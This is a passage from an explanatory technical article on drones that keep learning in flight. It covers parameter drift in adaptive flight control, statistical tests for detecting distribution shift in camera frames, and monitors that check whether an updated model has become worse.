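These slower rounds can cause their own kind of drift. When the encoder changes, it may assign a different numerical code to the same wind. A policy that had learned to lean left for one code might then receive that code when the wind comes from the other side. Xing and colleagues therefore run all the stored flight data through the new encoder after each update, so that old and new winds share one set of codes, and then retrain the policy. They say this reduces the drift but don't claim that it eliminates it.

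A second safeguard keeps the codes close to a standard bell-curve distribution, because the policy trains on random codes from that distribution. Without this safeguard, the real codes can drift away from the ones the policy trained on. If the software applies the safeguard before the encoder has learned to separate the winds, different winds can get nearly the same code.

All the real flights used controlled wind, motion capture and off-board computing. Flying a figure of eight also kept the commands varied, so the flights avoided the steady conditions in which drift is most likely. Xing and colleagues warn that outdoors the system could treat sensor noise as a real change in the drone's behaviour and update the policy wrongly. At 50 steps a second, an error of 1 cm/s in the difference between two consecutive velocity readings looks like an acceleration of 0.5 m/s².

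### Limiting the drift

The simplest protection is a dead zone, which skips the update when the prediction error is small. With a threshold of 0.3 m/s², for example, ordinary sensor noise would no longer change the parameters. However, the model would never correct real errors below the threshold. A dead zone that small would also not stop the drift in the throttle example, because each downdraught causes an error of 1 m/s².

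Parameter bounds limit how far the drift can go. If the software keeps *a* between 15 and 25, the controller stays well away from the unstable range below 6. Zhou and colleagues use such bounds, and on the real drone they also cut the step size to a fifth of its value in simulation to avoid overreacting to noisy data. Smaller steps also slow useful learning. To set the bounds, engineers must know the possible values in advance, and a badly damaged propeller may put the true value outside them.

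An operator could also restore the tested parameters before every take-off. With one downdraught a minute, a half-hour flight would lower *a* only from 20 to about 19.1. But the drone would have to relearn any lasting change, such as a worn motor, on each flight.

Leakage pulls the parameters back continuously towards chosen values:

a ← a − η · (e · u + λ · (a − a₀))

where a₀ is the chosen value and λ sets the strength of the pull, with a matching term for b. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare changes of this sort to regularization in machine learning, which discourages extreme parameter values. Leakage cannot tell drift from real learning, however. Suppose a new payload adds a quarter to the drone's weight, so that the true a falls from 20 to 16, and the drone learns this correctly while climbing. If it then hovers for long enough, weak leakage towards the old values (a = 20, b = 0) moves a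 back to about 18.9. Nor does leakage always prevent instability. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which bursting occurred both with and without it.

Stored data can replace some of the missing variety. If the software keeps one reading from hover and one from the climb at u = 0.9, and uses both in every update, only a = 20 and b = 0 fit both readings. This approach, called concurrent learning, is the flight-control counterpart of replay. It needs varied data during only one limited period, not continually. But stored readings can go out of date. With the heavier payload, the true acceleration at u = 0.9 is 14.4 m/s², while the stored value is still 18. Xing and colleagues also keep all their old flight data, but each stretch of flight has its own z, so readings from different conditions need not conflict.

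The standard least-squares method gives new readings less and less influence and eventually stops adapting. Many systems instead multiply the weight of old data by a factor below 1 at each time step. Schlor and colleagues give 0.9 to 0.99 as the usual range. Even at 0.99 and 50 steps a second, data from a climb that ended ten seconds ago has less than 1% of its original weight, so during level flight the software soon loses the data that determined its parameters. To address part of this problem, Cao and colleagues propose an algorithm that identifies which combinations of parameters the data can determine and estimates those separately from the rest. Without noise, the error in the determined combinations shrinks exponentially. The drone still has no good information about the other combinations, which it may need for its next manoeuvre.

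The drone can get this information directly through deliberate excitation, which means adding small, known changes to its commands and observing the effect. If the throttle alternates between 0.48 and 0.52 once a second, the drone moves up and down by only about a centimetre, which may be too little. If the downdraughts of the earlier example blow half the time, a long-run least-squares fit to these data would still put a at about 8. Changes of 0.05 in each direction would bring the estimate to 16, but they would shake the drone with accelerations of 1 m/s², spoil some camera work and use extra energy. Control theorists have described this conflict between probing enough to learn and being cautious enough to fly well since 1960.

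Event-triggered learning limits probing to times when it seems necessary. In the method of Schlor and colleagues, the software continuously estimates the parameters and their uncertainty, but the controller keeps using a fixed model. If a statistical test finds a significant difference between the estimates and the model, the software deliberately excites the machine until the uncertainty is small enough, then updates the model once and stops probing. This avoids the usual cause of bursting because the controller never uses the estimates that drift during steady operation.

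The excitation phase also distinguishes between causes that the test cannot tell apart. A heavier payload and a steady downdraught both raise the throttle needed to hover, and the drone has to vary its throttle to tell which is responsible. This means making test movements just after something about the aircraft or the air has changed, possibly close to an obstacle. Schlor and colleagues tested the method only on a simulated electric motor and assumed that changes are rare and sudden. Outdoor wind changes constantly, so a drone would need a test that ignores ordinary gusts, and such a test would probably also be slow to detect gradual motor wear.

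## How can a drone notice that its surroundings have changed?

A change in the wind soon causes errors in the drone's predicted motion. When the camera images change, the drone has no such error to measure, because nobody supplies correct labels during flight. Its software can still test whether the latest frames and older ones are likely to come from the same distribution, which can reveal a change in p(x), the distribution of the inputs.

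The older frames form a reference set, a fixed sample from conditions in which engineers have tested the model. The software passes each frame through a neural network, the feature extractor, and compares a few hundred of the numbers it outputs, called the frame's features. Comparing pixels directly would be useless because nearly all of the 921,600 values in a 640 by 480 colour image change when the drone moves.

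### Testing a window of frames

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) combined feature extraction with statistical tests that compare two samples. One of these, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov or KS test, takes one feature at a time. Suppose the feature is brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. For every value z, the software calculates the share of reference frames with a brightness of z or less, F_ref(z), and the same share for the latest window of frames, F_new(z). The result of the test is the largest gap between them:

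Z = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|

If 20% of the reference frames and 12 of the latest 16 frames (75%) have a brightness of 0.4 or less, the gap at 0.4 is 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55. With a large reference set and independent frames, chance alone produces a gap above about 0.33 in only 5% of windows of 16, so the software reports a shift.

With hundreds of features, some will pass that limit by chance in almost every window. Rabanser and colleagues therefore apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of features. The small image network ResNet-18 produces 512 features. For a window of 16, the gap in at least one of them must then exceed about 0.54, so the gap in the example would only just be large enough. For a window of 64, a gap of about 0.27 is enough.

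The KS test can miss a change in how features combine. Dark frames and low-contrast frames may both be common in the reference set, while frames that are both dark and low in contrast are rare. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares all the features at once. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the usual estimate for n reference frames x and m new frames y:

MMD² = 1/(n(n−1)) · Σ k(x_i, x_j) + 1/(m(m−1)) · Σ k(y_i, y_j) − 2/(nm) · Σ k(x_i, y_j)

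The function k measures how similar two frames are. Rabanser and colleagues use k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for very different ones, with σ set from the typical distance between frames. The formula adds the average similarity within each group, leaving out the pairing of a frame with itself, and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. If those averages are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.5. If both groups come from the same distribution, MMD² is zero on average.

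To test whether 0.5 is unusually large, the software pools all the frames, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and calculates MMD² again. If only 10 of 1,000 reshuffles reach 0.5, chance would produce a value that large about 1% of the time. According to *B-tests* (2013), the computation needed for the estimate grows with the square of the number of frames, though a less precise version needs only one pass through separate pairs of frames.

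Rabanser and colleagues tested these methods on small images of digits and everyday objects. They added noise and distortions to the images and changed how often each class appeared. Using the outputs of an already trained classifier as features worked best. This is convenient for a drone that runs a classifier anyway, but it causes problems if the classifier keeps learning.

### Scoring a single frame

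Out-of-distribution detection checks each frame separately, so the drone doesn't have to wait for a window of frames to fill. The simplest score is the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to the most likely class, and the software flags a frame if this falls below a threshold. This takes almost no extra computation, but it fails when the model is confident and wrong.

A more elaborate score, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a frame's features lie from those of the training images. Before deployment, engineers calculate the average features μ of each class and a matrix Σ that describes how much the features vary and which of them vary together. In flight, the software extracts the features f of a new frame and calculates

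D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

for every class. It keeps the smallest result and flags the frame if that exceeds a threshold. If the features vary independently, D² is simply the sum of (difference ÷ usual spread)². A difference of 1 in a feature that usually varies by 2 adds only 0.25, while a difference of 0.5 in a feature that usually varies by 0.1 adds 25. The distance therefore gives most weight to differences that are rare in the training data.

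Even a perfect score can't separate frames that look alike. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, use a standard result from decision theory. With equal numbers of familiar and shifted frames,

lowest possible error rate = ½ · (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Light haze might give a TV of 0.2, in which case even the best possible detector would misjudge 40% of single frames. Gabetni and colleagues found standard out-of-distribution methods ineffective for shifts that affect the whole image. They got better results by training a detector on familiar images and an unlabelled mixture of familiar and shifted ones, but the mixture must already include the new conditions.

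### Adding up evidence during a flight

Sequential methods update a running total with each reading, so weak evidence can accumulate without a fixed window. The oldest in common use is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which dates from 1954. Suppose the software takes one reading a second, such as the Mahalanobis distance of the current frame, and rescales it so that readings in familiar conditions have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After each reading it calculates

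C ← max(0, C + reading − 0.5)

The 0.5 subtracted from each reading is an allowance for ordinary variation. Starting from zero, readings of 1.4, 0.2 and 1.9 give totals of 0.9, 0.6 and 2.0. In familiar conditions, the allowance pulls the total back towards zero. After a lasting change, the total climbs until it passes a threshold and triggers an alarm.

If the readings are independent and follow a bell curve, a threshold of 5 produces a false alarm about every 16 minutes. It detects a rise of one standard deviation after about 10 seconds. Raising the threshold to 8 reduces false alarms to about one every five hours and increases the delay to only 16 seconds. Because of the allowance, a change that raises the readings by less than 0.5 on average may go unnoticed for a long time. The same calculation works for flight control if the readings are errors in predicted motion.

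ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, detects changes without a preset normal level. It stores a window of recent readings and repeatedly splits them into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it reports a change and discards the older part. The window therefore grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change. Because ADWIN compares new readings only with recent ones, a drone that takes off in thick fog and stays in it may never get an alarm, even if its model was never trained on fog.

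Conformal test martingales make weaker assumptions about the readings than CUSUM. The software gives each frame a strangeness score and calculates p, the share of frames so far that are at least as strange. It then updates a quantity S as if it were a gambler's capital. One possible rule is

S ← S · 2(1 − p)

A p of 0.05 multiplies the capital S by 1.9, while a p of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.2. As long as nothing changes, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the factor averages 1 and the bets have no expected profit. The chance that S ever reaches 100 times its starting value is then at most 1%. If every frame suddenly had a p of 0.05, S would pass that level after eight frames.

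Detection is that fast only at the start of a flight. Ordinary frames multiply S by 1 on average, but a typical run of them shrinks it, and after 100 frames S is usually below a trillionth of its starting value. It would then take about 55 strange frames to reach the alarm level. The computer scientist Vladimir Vovk's CUSUM version avoids this delay by comparing S with its lowest earlier value. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) restates his proof that an alarm level of γ gives an average of at least γ observations before a false alarm. It also notes that Vovk's analysis does not guarantee how quickly the method detects a real change, and proposes a version that keeps starting new bets and detects changes sooner.

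*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) applies the idea to deciding when to train a new model. Its method splits the training data into three parts and trains three predictors, each on two of the parts. Each predictor's martingale runs first on the remaining part, which supplies familiar examples, and then on new data. Retraining starts when two of the three martingales reach the alarm level. In one simulation, the target was an average of a million observations before an unnecessary retraining, which would be about nine hours of flight at 30 frames a second.

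These guarantees require exchangeable data, meaning that every order of the observations is equally likely. The near-identical frames of a video break this condition.

### Three detection tools on aerial photographs

Almansour and Tonguz at Carnegie Mellon University tested three open-source tools that drone engineers could use. Alibi-Detect and NannyML supplied the window tests, and PyTorch-OOD supplied the single-frame scores. They trained three networks to classify aerial scenes from the RESISC45 collection, then tested the networks on two other collections, AID and UCMerced, using only the scene types each shares with RESISC45.

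| Network | New collection | Accuracy on RESISC45 | Accuracy on the new collection | Percentage points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | AID | 97.47% | 88.21% | 9.26 |
| ResNet-18 | UCMerced | 98.21% | 84.37% | 13.84 |
| ResNet-50 | AID | 97.68% | 90.98% | 6.70 |
| ResNet-50 | UCMerced | 98.42% | 88.16% | 10.26 |
| ViT-B/16 | AID | 97.89% | 93.34% | 4.55 |
| ViT-B/16 | UCMerced | 98.84% | 91.47% | 7.37 |

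Each network has two RESISC45 scores because each pair of collections shares different scene types. Every network lost accuracy on the unfamiliar photographs, so a useful monitor should have raised an alarm in all six cases.

The researchers ran eight window tests, four from each tool, on separate windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Larger windows generally improved detection, but more for some tests than others. With ResNet-18 and UCMerced, the Cramér-von Mises test in Alibi-Detect had a high detection rate even with 16 images. This test resembles KS but uses the whole difference between the two curves, not just the largest gap. NannyML's Hellinger test, which compares histograms, rarely detected the shift in small windows. The same test could do better or worse with another network or collection, so good results on one shift don't guarantee good results on another.

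The software and hardware affected the tests' speed as much as the statistical methods did. Both tools include a KS test, and Alibi-Detect's ran faster. Alibi-Detect's MMD test and one other of its tests ran on the graphics processor and took less time than the tests that ran on the main processor.

The single-frame scores were quick but inaccurate. The next table gives their results with ResNet-18 on the shift to UCMerced. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The false-alarm column shows how many familiar images a method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the shifted ones.

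| Method | What it uses | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Highest class probability | 0.724 | 83.0% | 0.25 ms |
| MaxLogit | Highest raw class score | 0.726 | 83.4% | 0.15 ms |
| Mahalanobis | Distance from training features | 0.773 | 85.4% | 3.71 ms |
| NCI | Features | 0.726 | 88.0% | 0.67 ms |
| ReAct | Adjusted internal signals | 0.732 | 83.9% | 0.69 ms |
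| ASH | Adjusted internal signals | 0.713 | 84.5% | 0.99 ms |

The Mahalanobis distance had the best AUROC but took the longest to compute. When set to detect 95% of shifted frames, it raised more false alarms than simple confidence, so the extra computation would not help an operator who needs to catch nearly every shifted frame.

All these results come from tests on separate photographs, without flying a drone. The tests ran on a computer with an NVIDIA Tesla T4, a data-centre graphics card, and a drone's computer would probably take longer. The reported times also exclude feature extraction and the wait for a window to fill. The window detection rate counts only shifted windows, so it does not include false alarms on familiar ones. Almansour and Tonguz acknowledge that moving between collections changes several things at once, so the results don't show how well the tools would detect dusk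 or snow alone.

### False alarms and delay at 30 frames a second

A false-alarm rate of 5% is common in research, but it is far too high for continuous monitoring. At 30 frames a second, a camera fills 6,750 windows of 16 frames in an hour. Testing each window at the 5% rate would produce about 338 false alarms an hour. To get only one an hour, engineers would have to lower the rate to about 0.015% per window, which makes small shifts harder to detect. A test based on reshuffling would also need thousands of reshuffles per window to measure such a small probability.

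Scores based on a single frame do worse. At the confidence threshold that caught 95% of shifted images in the Carnegie Mellon tests, a drone over familiar ground would wrongly flag about 25 frames every second.

Longer windows reduce the number of tests but delay the alarm. A window of 64 frames takes 2.1 seconds to fill, during which a drone flying at 15 m/s covers 32 metres. If the surroundings change halfway through a window, the alarm may not come until the end of the next one, 32 metres later. That delay may be acceptable for a change of season, but it is too long when a drone flies into a fog bank that hides a power line.

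Near-identical frames also make these tests unreliable. Suppose each frame's brightness has a correlation of 0.9 with that of the frame before. A standard approximation for the equivalent number of independent frames is

n · (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) = 64 × 0.1/1.9 ≈ 3.4

where n is the number of frames and ρ the correlation. KS and MMD tests normally assume independent frames, so they treat 64 near-copies as 64 separate pieces of evidence. The effect on false alarms is large. If a simple test of average brightness has a 5% false-alarm rate for 64 independent frames, it will raise an alarm in more than 60% of windows at this correlation. Two seconds of video show one field, while the reference set shows hundreds of places, so nearly every window looks unusual.

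Taking frames further apart removes most of the correlation between them. With the same frame-to-frame correlation, frames one second apart have a correlation of only about 0.04. But 64 such frames take over a minute to collect, and the drone flies almost a kilometre in that time. Engineers can instead run the test on complete earlier flights in familiar conditions, count how often it would have raised an alarm, and set the threshold accordingly. They need many flights to do this well, because one hour over one valley provides little evidence about other places.

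### Harmless changes and invisible errors

Even with an accurate alarm, the operator can't tell whether the model is making mistakes. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect detector that flagged every image from outside the familiar test set and no others. They tested it on 27 kinds of unfamiliar data, with two networks for each. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. It missed a larger share when the images had changed in brightness or sharpness. The missed errors were on familiar images.

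The perfect detector also rejected many correct answers. In one example, brightening the pictures reduced the network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A detector that flags every brightened picture correctly identifies the change, but the network still classifies four out of five of those pictures correctly.

A test closer to aviation shows both problems. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) monitored a small detector that finds the runway in images of an aircraft's approach. Their input check measured each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (how varied the pixel values are), and rejected any image with a value that was extreme compared with the training images. The researchers used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the detector had not trained on, then damaged them with software.

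| Images | Detector wrong | Images the check rejected | Share of the detector's errors it caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 20.2% | 19.1% | 20% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 96% |
| Medium blur, as through frosted glass | 38.6% | 19.4% | 16% |

In heavy fog, the check rejected almost every image, although the detector was still right on 71% of them. The frosted blur nearly doubled the detector's errors but barely changed the rejection rate, because it hardly affected the four properties the check measured. An operator watching only the rejection rate would have treated the fog as an emergency and missed the blur, which was more harmful.

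Dario and colleagues found that adding two other monitors to the input check helped catch errors. One compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the intended approach, and the other looked for unusual signals inside the detector. On undamaged images, the combination caught 48% of the errors, but it also rejected correct results on 31% of all images, which they consider too many for a safety-critical system.

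The harm from a shift depends on how sensitive the model is to that particular change. In *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, Landers (2026) proves a limit on how much a fixed model's expected error can vary during deployment:

variance of the error ≤ (β²T/π²) · ∫ E‖J · v‖² dt, with the integral running from 0 to T

Here T is the length of the deployment, and v is the speed and direction of change in the inputs. J describes how strongly the model's output responds to each input, and β links changes in output to changes in error. J · v is small if the inputs change in a direction the model hardly responds to, even if they change a lot.

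Suppose a model's output is 3a + 0.1b, where a is the sharpness of edges and b is the colour of the ground. If b rises by 1, the output rises by 0.1. If a rises by 0.2, the output rises by 0.6. A test that measures only the size of the shift in the inputs would score the change in b five times higher, even though the change in a affects the output six times as much.

Landers turned this into a monitoring score that multiplies the squared speed of the drift by the model's sensitivity in that direction. On air-quality and electricity data, a short running average of the score had a correlation of 0.31 to 0.35 with the next change in error, which is modest but better than measuring the drift alone. Landers got a stronger result with ageing gas sensors, where training a model to respond less to the four directions in which earlier readings had drifted lowered its average loss on later data from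 2.15 to 1.24. With random directions instead, the loss averaged 2.12.

None of this work involved drones or models that keep learning. The limit also holds only if changes in the model's output account for changes in its error. Landers tested a case in which the correct answer became more or less likely as the inputs shifted, and the error varied even though the model hardly responded to the drift. In the extreme case, as with the frozen lake described earlier, the inputs don't change at all, so a shift test has nothing to detect.

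A shift test also can't detect gaps in what the model has learned. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a road-sign detector whose training settings caused it to miss one sign that was present in the training data. A shift test wouldn't flag that sign, because it resembles the data the model was trained on.

Labelling a few well-chosen frames can help separate harmless shifts from harmful ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to tell new frames from reference frames. If it can tell them apart, a person labels the frames it most confidently identifies as new, and engineers check the drone's model on those. A drone could save these frames for inspection after landing. Because they are the most unusual frames, poor results on them are a warning sign, not a measure of accuracy over the whole flight.

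### Keeping the reference fixed while the model learns

All these comparisons depend on the same image always producing the same features. This no longer holds if the drone extracts features with its own vision model and that model keeps learning. After an update, a clear summer frame may produce different features from those in the reference set, so the test may report a shift when only the model has changed.

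An update can also hide a real shift. As a model trains on foggy frames, it may learn to produce much the same features for a tree in fog as for a tree in sunshine. This helps it recognise trees, but it removes the difference that the test relies on. The alarm may then stop while the fog is as thick as before, and the operator could wrongly conclude that it has cleared.

Dario and colleagues make a related argument for input checks that don't use the model's internal signals. When a monitor built on those signals finds something unusual, engineers can't tell whether the input has changed or the model has misread it. If the drone keeps learning, the model itself may also have changed since engineers set up the monitor.

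The simplest remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the feature extractor only for monitoring. The copy uses memory and has to process frames alongside the learning model, though it can process one frame a second instead of 30. Monitoring simple properties such as brightness and edges takes less memory and computation but misses changes like the frosted blur. Engineers could also pass the stored reference images through the new model after every update. That would stop the false alarms caused by outdated features, but the model could still have become insensitive to fog.

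The reference images have to stay fixed as well. Suppose the software compares each day's frames with the previous day's, and the average brightness falls by 1% a day as winter approaches. No single day looks unusual, yet after 60 days the frames are 45% darker. Comparing them with a fixed set of summer images would reveal the change, but it would also trigger alarms all winter, even after engineers had tested the model in snow.

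Engineers can deal with this by adding a winter reference set after testing the model on labelled winter images. The software then raises an alarm only if new frames match neither set. The summer set stays unchanged, and the drone isn't allowed to add sets itself, because any condition would then count as normal once the drone had flown in it for long enough. Each added set also makes alarms rarer, and some of the lost alarms would have been justified.

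Whenever the model changes, engineers have to refit and retest any monitor that predicts its errors. Guérin and colleagues point out that the ideal error monitor depends on the model's parameters, because a different version makes different mistakes. Engineers can refit and retest the monitor as part of a gated update, but this is much harder when a model learns in flight. The Zurich flight-control systems, for example, produce a new version every five to ten seconds.

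## How can an operator tell that the learned model has become worse?

To tell that an update has damaged the model, the operator has to check the model's outputs or the way the aircraft flies. A test on the incoming images cannot reveal the damage, because the update changes the model, not the images. After such an update, a drone may start missing branches even over a familiar field on a clear summer day.

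| Signal | What it needs | What it misses | How soon it responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on a fixed labelled test set | Labelled examples kept out of training | Conditions absent from the set | After an update, before the next flight |
| Disagreement with a frozen earlier model | Memory and computing time for a second model | Errors that both models make | At every frame |
| Disagreement with a second sensor | A sensor that measures the same quantity in another way | Shared errors, and anything the sensor cannot measure | At every measurement |
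| Gap between predicted and measured motion | The drone's own motion sensors | Errors that cancel out in steady flight | Within a fraction of a second |
| Sequential tracking of error | Correct answers for a random sample of recent data | Small or brief increases | Hours to weeks, as labels arrive |
| Rotor-speed indicator of instability | Fast rotor-speed readings and a normal reference | Vision errors and sudden failures | Under a second |

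### A fixed set of labelled examples

Engineers can test every new version of the model on the same set of labelled examples that they never use for training. If the error rises, the update caused it, because nothing else has changed. They have to count errors separately for each kind of light, season and terrain, since an update can lower the average error while raising the error in forest.

Flight control also needs a test set. The drifted throttle model described earlier would pass a test on hover recordings, but a test on one stored recording of a hard climb would reveal the error while the drone was still on the ground. However, the recording reflects the aircraft as it was when the recording was made, so after a change of payload even a correct update would seem to fail.

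The set has to be large enough to separate real damage from chance. If p₀ is the old miss rate and p₁ the rate that the operator wants to detect, the usual approximation for the number of objects is

n = [(1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% in a one-sided test, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Detecting an increase from 5% to 10% takes about 150 labelled objects, of which the old model would miss 7.5 on average and the worse one 15. The formula assumes that the operator already knows the old rate well and that the objects are independent. Frames of the same branch are not independent, so 150 of them provide little more information than one.

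Each condition needs its own 150 objects, so ten conditions need 1,500. Ten separate tests at the 5% level also have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the model is as good as before. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.5% per test reduces that chance to about 5%, but each condition then needs about 265 objects.

Running both versions on the same objects uses the labels more efficiently, because only the objects where the versions differ affect the comparison. Suppose the new version misses 15 objects that the old one found and finds 5 that the old one missed. If the two were equally good, a result at least this bad for the new version would occur only about 2% of the time.

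A computer that processes 30 images a second can check a set of 10,000 in less than six minutes, which is practical before take-off. But if the system updates every five seconds, it could check only 150 images between updates, even if its computer did nothing else.

### Disagreement with an earlier model

A drone can carry a frozen copy of an earlier, tested model and run it on the same frames as the learning model. In shadow mode, engineers make this comparison before the new version controls anything. If the models disagree on a share d of the frames, then

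|new error rate − old error rate| ≤ d

If the old model has an error rate of 5% and the new model disagrees with it on 4% of inputs, the new model's error rate is between 1% and 9%. This range holds only if the old model's error rate is still 5% in the current flight's conditions, and the operator usually knows that rate only from earlier tests. If fog has raised it to 30% and the models still disagree on 4% of inputs, the new model's error rate is between 26% and 34%.

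Disagreement between the old and new models also rises when the new one has learned something useful, so someone has to check which model is right. Suppose 1,000 frames each contain one branch. The old model misses 50 branches and the new one misses 80, including 45 that both miss. They disagree on 40 frames, with the new model wrong on 35 and the old one wrong on 5. A person can establish that the update caused 30 extra misses by labelling only those 40 frames.

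That person never sees the 45 branches that both models miss. Shared errors are probably common, because the new model started from the old one's parameters and trained on many of the same recordings. If the old model also supplied pseudo-labels, training made the new one more likely to repeat its mistakes. If both models classify thin wires as sky, their disagreement rate on wires will be zero however many they miss. A labelled test set that includes wires would reveal the problem.

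Like the reference images for input tests, the frozen copy has to stay fixed, or many small changes could add up unnoticed.

### Disagreement with a second sensor

A laser rangefinder or radar can catch an error that the old and new vision models share, provided that it measures the same quantity and fails under different conditions. For distances, the software can divide the gap between the two measurements by its expected spread:

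gap in standard deviations = |camera distance − laser distance| / √(σ_camera² + σ_laser²)

If the camera model estimates 12 m with a typical error of 1 m, and the laser measures 9 m with a typical error of 0.1 m, the gap is about 3 standard deviations. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about every 12 seconds at 30 measurements a second. The software should therefore wait for several large gaps in a row, which takes a fraction of a second.

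A forward-pointing laser cannot check an obstacle to the side, and no distance measurement can confirm that ice is thick enough to land on. Dense fog can disturb both the camera and the laser. The laser is also a much weaker check if it supplied the training labels. If it reads 5% too long, a camera model trained on it will too, so comparing the two will not reveal the error.

### The gap between predicted and measured motion

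A drone can calculate the residual, the difference between its predicted and measured motion, at every control step from sensors it already carries. A large residual may come from a gust, a chipped propeller or a bad update. Running a frozen dynamics model alongside the learning one helps to separate these causes. If both models' residuals rise, the air or the aircraft has probably changed, but if only the learning model's residual rises, the update is the more likely cause.

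A small residual in steady flight is weak evidence that the model is sound. The drifted throttle model has no residual at hover, but in a gentle climb at u = 0.6 it predicts 11.4 m/s² when the true acceleration is 12 m/s². A learning model also reduces its residual as it adapts, even if it adjusts the wrong parameter, as in the downdraught example.

### Monitors for NASA's learning F-15

NASA faced a similar problem in the 2000s with a modified F-15 fighter whose Intelligent Flight Control System used neural networks to adjust the controls. According to Williams, in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*, the aim was to improve performance in normal flight and stabilise the aircraft after failures such as a locked control surface. SpaceNews reported that the team had evaluated a network that learned during flight.

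*Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* describes three checks for such networks. The first, a novelty detector, flags readings outside the normal range of the data and uses their size and duration to distinguish a passing disturbance from a failure. The second tracks the learning with a Lyapunov function, a quantity comparable to energy that falls as a stable system settles. If it keeps rising, the learning may be going wrong. The third gives each network output a validity index that indicates how far to trust it. In the developers' own study of the F-15 system, the novelty detector filtered out passing disturbances and detected failures.

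Gupta and Schumann's *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers* describes a tool that calculates an error bar around the network's output during operation. An error bar can reveal a gap in the data before the residual does. Suppose a drone fits a and b to 100 readings in which the throttle alternates between 0.48 and 0.52, with independent noise of 0.5 m/s² per reading. The standard error of the predicted acceleration is 0.05 m/s² at hover, but 1.0 m/s² at u = 0.9. While the drone is still hovering, its software can calculate that it has enough data to hover but too little to climb hard.

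The error bar is reliable only if the model has the right form. Downdraughts violate that assumption, so the software could calculate a narrow error bar around a wrong prediction.

### Tracking the error as labels arrive

An operator can also label a random sample of frames from recent flights and track the model's error rate on them. If the operator repeats an ordinary statistical test after every batch of labels, each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. In a simulation in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021), continuous checking with an ordinary confidence bound soon exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate of 10%.

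Their own method starts with a labelled sample from familiar conditions. From this sample, the software calculates U, an upper bound on the model's normal error rate, and the operator chooses a tolerance ε, such as 5 percentage points. After each new labelled result, the software calculates L, a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment. It raises an alarm when

L > U + ε

L comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that, with high probability, are all correct at once. The operator can therefore check as often as they like, and the chance of ever getting a false alarm stays below a chosen limit.

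This protection makes the alarm less sensitive. In one simulation with 1,000 labelled examples from familiar conditions, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. For a model with a measured error rate of 10%, an alarm with a 5-point tolerance would sound only on convincing evidence that the error rate was above 17.5%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested whether the method ignores harmless changes. They trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then distorted the images in several ways. Only translation, which moves the digit within the image and hardly affects a human reader, was consistently harmful. They separately added three levels of fog to small photographs and used a classifier that outputs a set of possible labels. Only the thickest fog consistently made the classifier leave the correct label out of its set too often.

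*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* shows that its method takes longer, on average, to detect a smaller rise in error, so a drone whose model has become slightly worse can fly for a long time before the method raises an alarm.

A long good record further delays detection when the software tracks the average error since deployment. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also uses this average. Suppose a drone has 1,000 labelled results with 5% errors, and an update then raises the error rate to 20%. The average passes 10% only after another 500 labelled results, and ruling out chance would take more. Restarting the calculation with every new model version avoids this delay.

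If the change could come at any time, the software can start a new test with each labelled result and raise an alarm when any test detects a change. The operator is then guaranteed an average of at least 1/δ labelled results before a false alarm, where δ is the highest false-alarm probability allowed for each test. If δ is 5%, the guaranteed average is only 20 results. To guarantee an average of 10,000, δ must be 0.01%, which delays alarms about real changes.

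The sample of frames to be labelled has to be random. Many systems instead select the frames the model is uncertain about, and the error rate on those will be higher than the rate over the whole flight. The statistical guarantees assume independent results, so one frame from each encounter is better than many consecutive frames. A person also cannot label a branch that is not visible in the image.

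### Failures too rare to count

An operator can count complete failures without labelling images, but this takes a great many flights. Police1's *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (2026) reports a claim by Adam Bry, chief executive of the drone maker Skydio, that about 1 in 1,000 flights now ends with the drone unable to land back in its dock, down from about 1 in 100 when the company introduced the dock. This is not a crash rate, because such a drone may land safely elsewhere, and it is the company's own figure, so it gives only a rough idea of how rare these failures are.

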